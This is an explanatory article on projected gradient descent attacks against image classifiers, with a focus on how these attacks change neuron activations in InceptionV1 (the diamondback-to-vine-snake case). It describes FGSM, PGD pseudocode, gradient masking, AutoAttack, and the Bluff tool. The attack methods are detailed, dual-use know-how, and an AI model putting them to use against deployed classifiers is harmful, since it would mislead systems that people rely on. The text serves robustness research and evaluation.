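# Projected gradient descent attacks on image classifiers and the neurons they exploit

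## Image classifiers, their neurons and adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method of altering an image slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, gives it the wrong label. The attacker sets a limit on the alteration in advance, and at low limits few people would notice any change. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, applied PGD to photographs of diamondback snakes until a widely studied classifier labelled them vine snakes. The attack strongly activated neurons in the classifier that normally respond to blue things, such as blue birds, even though vine snakes are green.

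The blue-bird neurons may have caused the mistake, but the fact that they changed under attack doesn't prove it. Changing the pixels alters thousands of numbers inside the network, and many of those changes may not affect the final label. Understanding why it is hard to tell whether a changed neuron caused the error requires some knowledge of the classifier's parts.

### From pixels to class scores

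A digital colour image is an array of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. In the usual 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*), and one step on that scale is called a grey level. Many programs divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

The classifier in the snake study is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Its designers entered it in the ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest held every year since 2010 and described by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The contest's classification data consist of about 1.2 million photographs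 in 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 is far behind current networks, but researchers who study the insides of networks kept returning to it because they had already spent thousands of hours studying its neurons.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The first layer takes a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies its 147 values by 147 weights (numbers that training has set) and adds up the results. It then repeats the calculation with the same weights at positions all over the image. The outcome is a map of 112 by 112 numbers, high wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The layer does this with 64 different sets of weights and so produces 64 maps. After each sum comes a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values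 with zero:

a = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the patch, w the weights, b a constant that training also sets, and a the output.

Each map, together with the detector that produces it, is a channel. Das and colleagues call a channel a neuron, the usual sense in studies of how attacks travel through a network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) instead uses "neuron" for a single position in the map. Das and colleagues take the largest value anywhere in a channel's map as its activation for an image. This is convenient but discards information, because a neuron that responds at one spot gets the same score as one that responds equally strongly across the whole picture.

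The opening layers are followed by nine modules, known in the interpretability literature as mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs detectors of several sizes (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5) in parallel and stacks their maps. A pooling step between some modules keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves the grid's height and width.

| Stage of InceptionV1 | Grid of positions | Neurons (channels) |
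|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 |
| Average over positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | none | 1,000 |

The nine modules together hold 5,488 neurons, any of which an attack might change.

A connection between two neurons in neighbouring layers is the set of weights that multiply the earlier neuron's outputs in the later neuron's sum. Positive weights excite the later neuron and negative weights inhibit it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced such connections through InceptionV1 in *Zoom In* (2020) and found that many of them make sense to a human reader. For instance, one neuron in mixed4c responds to cars. Wheels at the bottom of its patch excite it, as do car windows at the top.

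At the end of the network a final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums, one per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total, so that class k with logit zₖ gets

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax divides by a sum over all classes, so a class can gain probability even if its own logit doesn't change. Suppose that only two classes matter, and that the logits are 5 for diamondback and 3 for vine snake. The probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12. If an attack lowers the diamondback logit to 2 and leaves the vine snake logit at 3, the probability of vine snake rises to 0.73 and the prediction changes. So a neuron can contribute to an error by losing activation as well as by gaining it, and a search limited to neurons that gain activation could miss some of the neurons responsible.

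The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For these classifiers, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In the example, it rises from 0.13 to 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

To do so, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 150,528 numbers that each give the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes them all in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the loss to the pixels. These rates are accurate only for small changes to the image, because larger changes switch on some ReLUs that were at zero and switch off others. PGD therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling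 the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

### How a neuron gets a label such as "blue birds"

Nobody gives InceptionV1 a list of things to detect. Training sets the weights, and researchers name the neurons afterwards from two kinds of picture.

A feature visualisation is an image made to activate a neuron strongly. The researcher starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the image, and repeatedly moves the image along that gradient. The method is nearly the same as an adversarial attack, except for the quantity it raises. *Feature Visualization* reports that unconstrained optimisation produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns, and describes these patterns as closely related to adversarial examples. The paper obtains recognisable images by penalising fine-grained noise, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image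 slightly at every step so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain.

The other kind is a set of patches from real photographs, chosen because they activate the neuron most. These patches can correct a first impression. In *Feature Visualization*, the synthetic image for one neuron in mixed4a suggested that it responded to the top of a dog's head, with eyes. More varied synthetic images, some with no eyes at all, pointed to fur texture instead. The photographs also supported this reading, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

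*Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, argues that a synthetic image optimized to activate a neuron and photographs that activate it together make a strong case for a label. Everything in the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, which establishes a causal link. The photographs show what activates the neuron in practice and whether it also responds to something else. Neuron 55 in mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so no single label fits it. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and attributes them to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

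Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether neurons should be named at all. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they collected the images that most activated single neurons and did the same for random mixtures of neurons. The images for the mixtures looked just as coherent, so the team concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later reported that, in their experience, random mixtures often seem interpretable, but less often than single neurons do.

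A label like "blue birds" therefore summarizes how a neuron behaves on natural photographs and on synthetic images constrained to be reasonably natural. Attacked images are not constrained in this way. On those images, the blue-bird neuron may be responding to a faint pixel pattern in which no person would see anything blue or any bird, and a reader could not tell this from the label.

### Adversarial examples and the people who found them

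An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but makes a model give a wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the answer. Das and colleagues write the condition for this as M(x + δ) = t with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where M is the classifier, x the benign image, δ the perturbation, t the target class and ε the attack strength. The snake attack is targeted, with diamondback as the source class and vine snake as the target. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it tends to end in the nearest one. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) prefer the terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

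Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The architecture and weights are enough for a gradient attack. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. One common black-box approach is to build a substitute model and attack it, in the hope that the same inputs will also fool the target. White-box access is a strong assumption, which testers make to learn the worst case. Research on neurons requires access to the network's internals anyway, so the assumption adds no further requirement there.

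Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004 two groups showed that spammers could get past simple filters by changing a few words in a message. In 2013 two teams independently used gradients to find changes that would fool a classifier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, attacked malware detectors, including small neural networks. Their algorithm followed the gradient and, whenever the sample moved too far from the original, projected it back to the edge of the permitted region. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were instead trying to interpret what image networks had learned, according to Biggio and Roli, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a label. They expected to see changes in the background or in the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.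 Their paper gave adversarial examples their name. In one demonstration, a network labelled a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

In their 2013 papers, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, while Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and looked for the most confident error within that limit, as PGD does. Biggio and Roli defend the fixed limit as the better test of security because a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. However, it complicates interpreting neuron activations, because an attack that continues after the label has flipped also makes changes that were not needed for the error.

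### Measuring the size of a change

Describing an attack's strength requires a measure of the perturbation's size. Work on images mostly uses two such measures, called norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

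L-infinity and l2 limits allow very different changes to an image of 150,528 numbers. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to eight grey levels. If every number changes by the full 8/255, the l2 size of the change is 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. A change with an l2 size of 0.5, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.0013, a third of one grey level, and saving the image in 8-bit format would round it away. Concentrated on one number, a change of the same l2 size would shift it by about 128 grey levels, half the range. An l2 limit lets the attacker choose how to distribute the change between these extremes, whereas an l-infinity limit caps every number separately.

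The pixel scale matters just as much. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an l-infinity limit of 0.007. That was about one grey level on the network's own input scale, and one grey level would be 0.004 on a 0 to 1 scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why a tiny change to every pixel can greatly change a network's output. Consider a single weighted sum over n inputs whose weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × m × n, while the l-infinity size of the change stays ε however many inputs there are. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of one grey level (ε = 1/255), the sum rises by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about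 0.015. They argued that deep ReLU networks, though not single weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

Experiments with random noise support the same conclusion. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

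## How projected gradient descent finds a misleading image

Since random noise rarely fools a classifier, an attacker has to search for the changes that do. With projected gradient descent, the attacker looks for the image with the highest loss within the permitted distance of the benign image. If x₀ is the benign image, y its source class and L the loss, the problem is to

maximise L(x₀ + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x₀ + δ between 0 and 1

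The set of points within distance ε of x₀ is called a ball. Under the l-infinity norm, which limits each pixel value separately, this ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate the attack this way as half of a larger problem, in which training adjusts the weights to keep the highest loss the attacker can reach low.

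The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label changes in a jump and so has no useful gradient. PGD therefore uses the loss, which changes smoothly. The loss can rise without changing the label. For example, if the probability of the source class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51 and the label stays the same. Several of PGD's failures come from this mismatch between the loss and the label.

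### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the benign image. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

L(x₀ + δ, y) ≈ L(x₀, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Under an l-infinity limit, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε where it is negative, which gives

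x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x₀, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. The step uses only the sign of each gᵢ, so a pixel value with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one, and the perturbation covers the whole image. Under an l2 limit, the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which puts most of the change where the gradient is largest.

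For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is exact, and no perturbation within the box increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The method is only approximate for a deep network, but at the same ε, one still misclassified 89.4% of the attacked handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

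The approximation becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes during the step. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this weakens a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes limited to eight grey levels. One step reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92.7% to 27.5%, while 20 smaller steps reduced it to 0.8%. They also trained a copy of the network on one-step attacks. This copy would have appeared robust if tested with FGSM alone, because it classified 90.9% of images correctly under that one-step attack, but it classified none correctly under seven steps of PGD.

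### The projected gradient descent update

PGD repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size α and corrects the image after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest image inside it. The method is called "descent" because optimisation textbooks usually minimise, and climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

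For an l-infinity limit, projection means clipping each pixel value separately to the interval from x₀ᵢ − ε to x₀ᵢ + ε. For an l2 limit, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long and keeps its direction:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

A second clip then keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. This can't break the first limit, because the benign values already lie between 0 and 1, so any value it changes moves closer to its original. The l2 version also usually steps along the normalised gradient, g/‖g‖₂, instead of the gradient's signs.

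In pseudocode, the l-infinity attack with R restarts of T steps is:

```
repeat R times:
    x ← x0 + random values between −ε and +ε
    x ← clip(x, 0, 1)
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L(x, y) with respect to x
        x ← x + α · sign(g)
        x ← clip(x, x0 − ε, x0 + ε)
        x ← clip(x, 0, 1)
    keep x if its loss is the highest so far
return the kept x
```

The random start matters because the gradient at the benign image may be zero or point towards a poor local maximum. The attacker can also restart from new random points, and only one run has to succeed. Against a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, one run of 40 steps left 93.2% of the images correctly classified. Twenty restarts of 40 steps each lowered this to 90.4%, and 20 restarts of 100 steps each lowered it to 89.3%.

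The step size has to be large enough for the attack to reach the edge of the box and small enough for the gradient to stay informative along the way. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a limit of 0.3 on digits, and seven steps of two grey levels for a limit of eight on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps of ε/4 with five restarts, enough to cross the box about six times in each run.

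For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step, because that loss should now fall:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, t)))

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in more than the sign of the step. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote out the gradients of both losses in terms of the logits. An untargeted step lowers the source logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its current probability. A targeted step raises the target logit and lowers every other logit, again in proportion to its probability. The two attacks therefore act on different neurons, even if they start from the same photograph and end at the same wrong label.

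The other settings also leave marks on the image. In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify how an attacker had altered a photograph. It recognised each of eight PGD variants at least 95% of the time. The variants differed in step size (one or three grey levels), number of steps (8 or 16) and the classifier under attack. When the test also included in-between settings, the network's estimate of the number of steps was no better than always answering 12, the middle value, so the settings are hard to infer from the marks in general. Still, because the settings affect the image, a neuron that responds strongly to one set of PGD images may respond less to images from another PGD attack on the same class.

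### A worked example with one hidden neuron

A classifier with two inputs and one hidden neuron is small enough to attack by hand. Let m be the target logit minus the source logit:

m = −0.8 + (x₁ − 0.5) − 0.2(x₂ − 0.5) + 4h

h = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.52)

The classifier makes the error the attacker wants when m is above zero. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + eᵐ), which increases with m, so the attacker can follow the gradient of m directly. The benign input is (0.5, 0.5), the l-infinity limit is 0.1 and the step size is 0.04. The attack starts at the benign input to keep the arithmetic short.

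There the neuron's sum is 1.5 − 1.52 = −0.02, so the ReLU outputs zero and m = −0.8. An inactive ReLU also passes no gradient back, so the attacker's gradient comes only from the direct terms and is (1, −0.2). A step along this gradient raises x₁ and lowers x₂.

FGSM moves the full distance in that direction and arrives at (0.6, 0.4). Under the straight-line approximation, m would rise to −0.68. It actually reaches −0.36, because the neuron switched on along the way and now outputs 0.08. The attack still fails, and lowering x₂ was a mistake.

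PGD recomputes the gradient after its first small step. At (0.54, 0.46) the neuron's sum has just become positive, so the gradient is now (1 + 4·2, −0.2 + 4·1) = (9, 3.8), and its x₂ component has changed from negative to positive.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Neuron h | Margin m | Signs of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.800 | +, − |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.02 | −0.672 | +, + |
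| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.160 | +, + |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.172 | +, + |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.324 | +, + |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.400 | +, + |

At step 3 the gradient step takes x₁ to 0.62 and the projection pulls it back to 0.60. The same thing happens to x₂ at step 5. The label flips at step 3, and after step 5 the image stays in the corner of the box.

In this classifier, the neuron causes the error. Without it, the highest m anywhere in the box is −0.68, at (0.6, 0.4), so no attack within the limit could succeed. Setting h to zero in the final image gives m = −0.72 and restores the correct label. The neuron's activation alone would not have established this, because the neuron was also active after the failed one-step attack and at steps 1 and 2 of PGD, when the label was still correct. The smallest limit at which any attack succeeds is about 0.069, where h is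 0.19. PGD continued to the edge of its larger limit, where h reached 0.28, about 50% more than the error required.

A small change to the neuron shows why attackers use random starts. If the constant is 1.61 instead of 1.52, the neuron stays off along the whole path from (0.5, 0.5). PGD settles at (0.6, 0.4), where m = −0.68, and misses the corner (0.6, 0.6), where m = 0.04 and the attack succeeds. About 23% of random starting points lie in the part of the box where the neuron is already on, and PGD climbs from any of them to that corner. A few restarts would therefore probably find the error, but a longer run from the original start would not.

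### What 100,000 restarts found

A real network has thousands of neurons that switch on and off, so its loss could have many poor local maxima where PGD gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks and on networks they had trained to resist attack. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from the digit set and CIFAR-10, and ran each attack until its loss stopped rising.

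The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and for any one image the final losses from different starts clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The resulting images were far apart, with distances close to those between random points in the box and angles close to 90 degrees. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so the maxima had no more in common than random points would have.

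Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle, so the maxima did not form a single broad plateau. Even at the dip, the loss stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the benign image, so the first step of an attack can be a poor guide to where it will end.

One benign photograph therefore has many nearby misleading versions, which are about equally effective but have largely unrelated pixel patterns. A study that looks for the neurons involved by running PGD once per photograph examines only one of those versions, so the neurons it finds might be peculiar to that run. Or the different patterns might all act through the same few neurons in later layers. Mądry and colleagues compared images and losses, not activations, so their experiment doesn't show which is true.

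"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" calls PGD a "universal" first-order adversary because of this clustering. A first-order attacker uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The paper argues that if 100,000 starts all end at about the same loss, another gradient method is unlikely to find a much higher one, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. It compares this to modern cryptography, which promises security only against opponents with realistic computing power.

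They presented it as a conjecture and acknowledged that restarts only sample the box, so they can't rule out an isolated maximum with a much higher loss that no start reached. The evidence also came from a handful of images in small datasets, using their own networks and cross-entropy loss. It concerned how high the loss was rather than how many labels were wrong, which is what a security test measures.

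Later tests on Mądry and colleagues' own networks were fairly consistent with the conjecture. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that a stronger set of attacks reduced their CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from the published 47.04% to 44.04%. The most effective single attack in the set against their digit network used no gradients, so the conjecture does not cover it. On many networks by other researchers, however, PGD missed most of the errors.

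### Masked gradients

A failed PGD attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, since the gradient may have been useless, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable and found three ways it happens.

Some defences pass the image through a step with no usable derivative, such as certain kinds of denoising. Athalye and colleagues got past these by running the step normally in the forward pass but computing the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. For a denoiser this is nearly true, and the slightly wrong gradients still led to adversarial examples after enough steps. Other defences add randomness, so that each gradient reflects one random draw, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. A third group puts the image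 through a long loop of computation in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker then rewrites the image in terms of other variables, chosen so that the loop has no effect and can be skipped.

The team tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The methods broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the attack limits set in the defences' own papers. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking.

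Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, although an attacker with that freedom could turn every photograph into the same grey square.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
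- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list of signs of gradient masking might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, concluding that a defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust because of masking.

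PGD seldom fails on undefended networks like InceptionV1, so masking is a minor worry when researchers study only those networks. It is a serious worry when they compare an undefended network with a defended one. A neuron in the defended network may stay silent because it resists the attack, or because the gradient never reached it, as happened with the silent neuron in the worked example.

### AutoAttack and the choice of loss

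Masking can also arise by accident from the scale of the logits alone. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's labels. In the worked example, though, the starting margin becomes −800 and the probability of the target class becomes about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD can't move.

Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in a published defence for CIFAR-10. A PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss left the accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on benign images. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again. The true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%.

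Their remedy was a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the source logit, the maximum runs over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the source logit is 5 and the next two are 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier mislabels the image, so it also matches the attacker's aim more closely than cross-entropy does.

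Auto-PGD, a variant of projected gradient descent, adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the box of allowed images in one move, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Each update also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the search.

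Switching to the DLR loss strengthened the attack more than switching to Auto-PGD. Averaged over 43 defended models, the best ordinary PGD setting with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%. Ordinary PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%, and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user:

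| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | Raises the loss for the source class |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | Tries the nine most likely wrong classes in turn |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries, without gradients |

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Variety helps because the attacks fail on different networks. On one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, while Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44% and the whole suite cut it to 18.50%. Another defence had an accuracy of 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR attack. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers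 reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

### Testing the attacks themselves, 2024 to 2026

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is still the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its scores are upper limits on robustness, and other attacks can lower them. Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks in sequence on the leaderboard's top ten CIFAR-10 models and measured lower robustness than AutoAttack had on every one. The differences were only 0.07 to 0.99 percentage points, so AutoAttack is close to the best that current attacks can do on these models.

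Plain PGD doesn't always come close to AutoAttack. On one robust ImageNet model, Xie and colleagues measured 67.55% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, against 58.31% under AutoAttack. Changing only the loss, to the highest wrong-class probability minus the source-class probability, lowered the PGD figure to 59.20%. A two-stage attack with the same loss came within half a percentage point of AutoAttack on all 29 models they tested, in about 3% of the running time. The main complaint about AutoAttack has been how much computation it takes, and some researchers run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB, cuts 100 steps to 40 and attacks a quarter of the test images, which makes its figures hard to compare with the leaderboard's.

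The software can matter as much as the method. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and limited each attack to the same number of forward and backward passes. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved, across a range of attack strengths. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. The difference came from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, which a paper may not mention if it gives only the attack's name.

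Disputes about particular defences also continue. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field that includes a testing tool, calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established relative of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that faulty gradients had inflated the results of defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it.

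Breaking a new defence has mostly been work for specialists, since each defence may need its own adaptive attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, and asked whether language models could do this work. They give an agent a defence's paper and code, and the agent has to produce images that fool the defence. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real research defences. A later version that year reported 37% for a group of agents working together, and 87% on defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, so much of the difficulty evidently lay in untidy research code.

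All these tests judge an attack by its end result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, instead recorded every step of attacks on a small network trained on pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. Two versions of the network, trained against attacks of different strength, had clearly different robust accuracies. Yet their average loss rose along similar curves, and successive gradients agreed with each other to a similar degree. The step at which the label first changed distinguished the two versions much better. One small network is limited evidence, but in the worked example too, the loss rises at every step without showing when the label flips. A researcher who keeps only the final image cannot tell when the flip happened, and so cannot separate the activations that came before the error from those that PGD added afterwards.

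## Comparing typical activations: how diamondback snakes become vine snakes

A researcher who has only the finished attacked images can run them through the network and compare their activations with those of ordinary photographs. Neurons that are much more active on the attacked images may be causing the error. Das and colleagues obtained the snake result this way in 2020, using Bluff, a visualisation tool they had built for the purpose.

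*Massif* (2020) describes a forerunner of Bluff that displayed how a fast gradient attack, a one-step relative of PGD, made a classifier mistake giant pandas for armadillos. The tool sorted neurons into three groups, according to whether the attack suppressed them, newly activated them or left them active. It also ranked neurons by the weakest attack that changed their activation, and treated those that changed at the lowest strengths as the most vulnerable.

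This ranking can rule out neurons that a comparison at a single strength might not. If a neuron changes only at strengths well above the one at which the label flips, the flip can't depend on it. But a neuron that responds to a very weak attack may have no effect on the label. Even a neuron that does cause the error can start to change at a strength far below the one that flips the label. In the worked example with two inputs, the hidden neuron can switch on at a limit of about 0.007, roughly a tenth of the limit at which the first attack succeeds.

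### How Bluff selects neurons

Das and colleagues start from the fact that an attacked photograph is almost identical to the benign one, yet the network labels them differently, so their activations must diverge somewhere between input and output. Bluff is designed to find strongly active neurons where this happens, but the divergence could also come from small changes that add up across hundreds of neurons.

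Das and colleagues attacked InceptionV1 with targeted PGD under an l2 limit, at ten strengths up to 0.5. For each pair of classes, they collected benign photographs of the source class, benign photographs of the target class and, for every strength, only the attacked photographs that the network assigned to the target class. One class had more than 900 attacked images.

They then defined a neuron's importance for a set of images S as its median activation over the set:

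importance(n, S) = median of a(n, x) over all images x in S

Here a(n, x) is the highest value in neuron n's map for image x. The median keeps a few extreme images from dominating the result. The name "importance" is misleading because the formula measures only how active a neuron is, and the most active neurons may not matter to the prediction.

The excitation of a neuron is the change in its importance under attack:

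excitation(n) = importance(n, attacked) − importance(n, benign)

A negative value means the attack inhibits the neuron. Because the formula subtracts one median from another, its result can have the opposite sign from the change in most of the photographs. Suppose an attack changes a neuron's activation from 0 to 3 on one photograph, from 4 to 3 on another and from 10 to 12 on a third. The median change is +2. But the median activation is 4 before the attack and 3 after it, so the excitation is −1 and the neuron looks inhibited.

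Bluff also scores connections. To measure the influence of neuron m on neuron n in the next layer, it applies the weights between them to m's map, takes the highest result at any position, and then takes the median over images:

influence(m → n, S) = median over x in S of max(w ∗ A)

Here A is m's map for image x, w is the set of weights from m to n, and ∗ is the sliding multiplication that a convolutional layer performs. Influence is closer to a causal measure than importance is, because it uses the network's own weights to compute what m adds to n's sum at each position.

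Even so, a high influence doesn't mean that m is the reason n is active. The strongest signal from m may arrive in one part of the image, such as the sky, while n reaches its highest value in another, such as the snake's head, where m may contribute nothing. The measure also leaves out most inhibition. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a connection with only negative weights can't have a positive influence, however strongly it inhibits the later neuron. Das and colleagues regard this as a useful filter for unimportant connections, but it can hide a real cause. If an attack lowers m from 4 to 1 and the weight between the neurons is −0.5, n's sum rises by 1.5, but a drawing of influential connections doesn't show where the rise came from.

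A drawing of all 5,488 neurons would be unreadable, so Bluff shows a selection. In each of the nine modules, Das and colleagues kept the ten most important neurons for each benign class and the five most important for the attacked images at each strength. They chose these cut-offs by trial, not as statistical thresholds, to remove minor neurons from the drawing. This works because a small minority of neurons are far more important than the rest.

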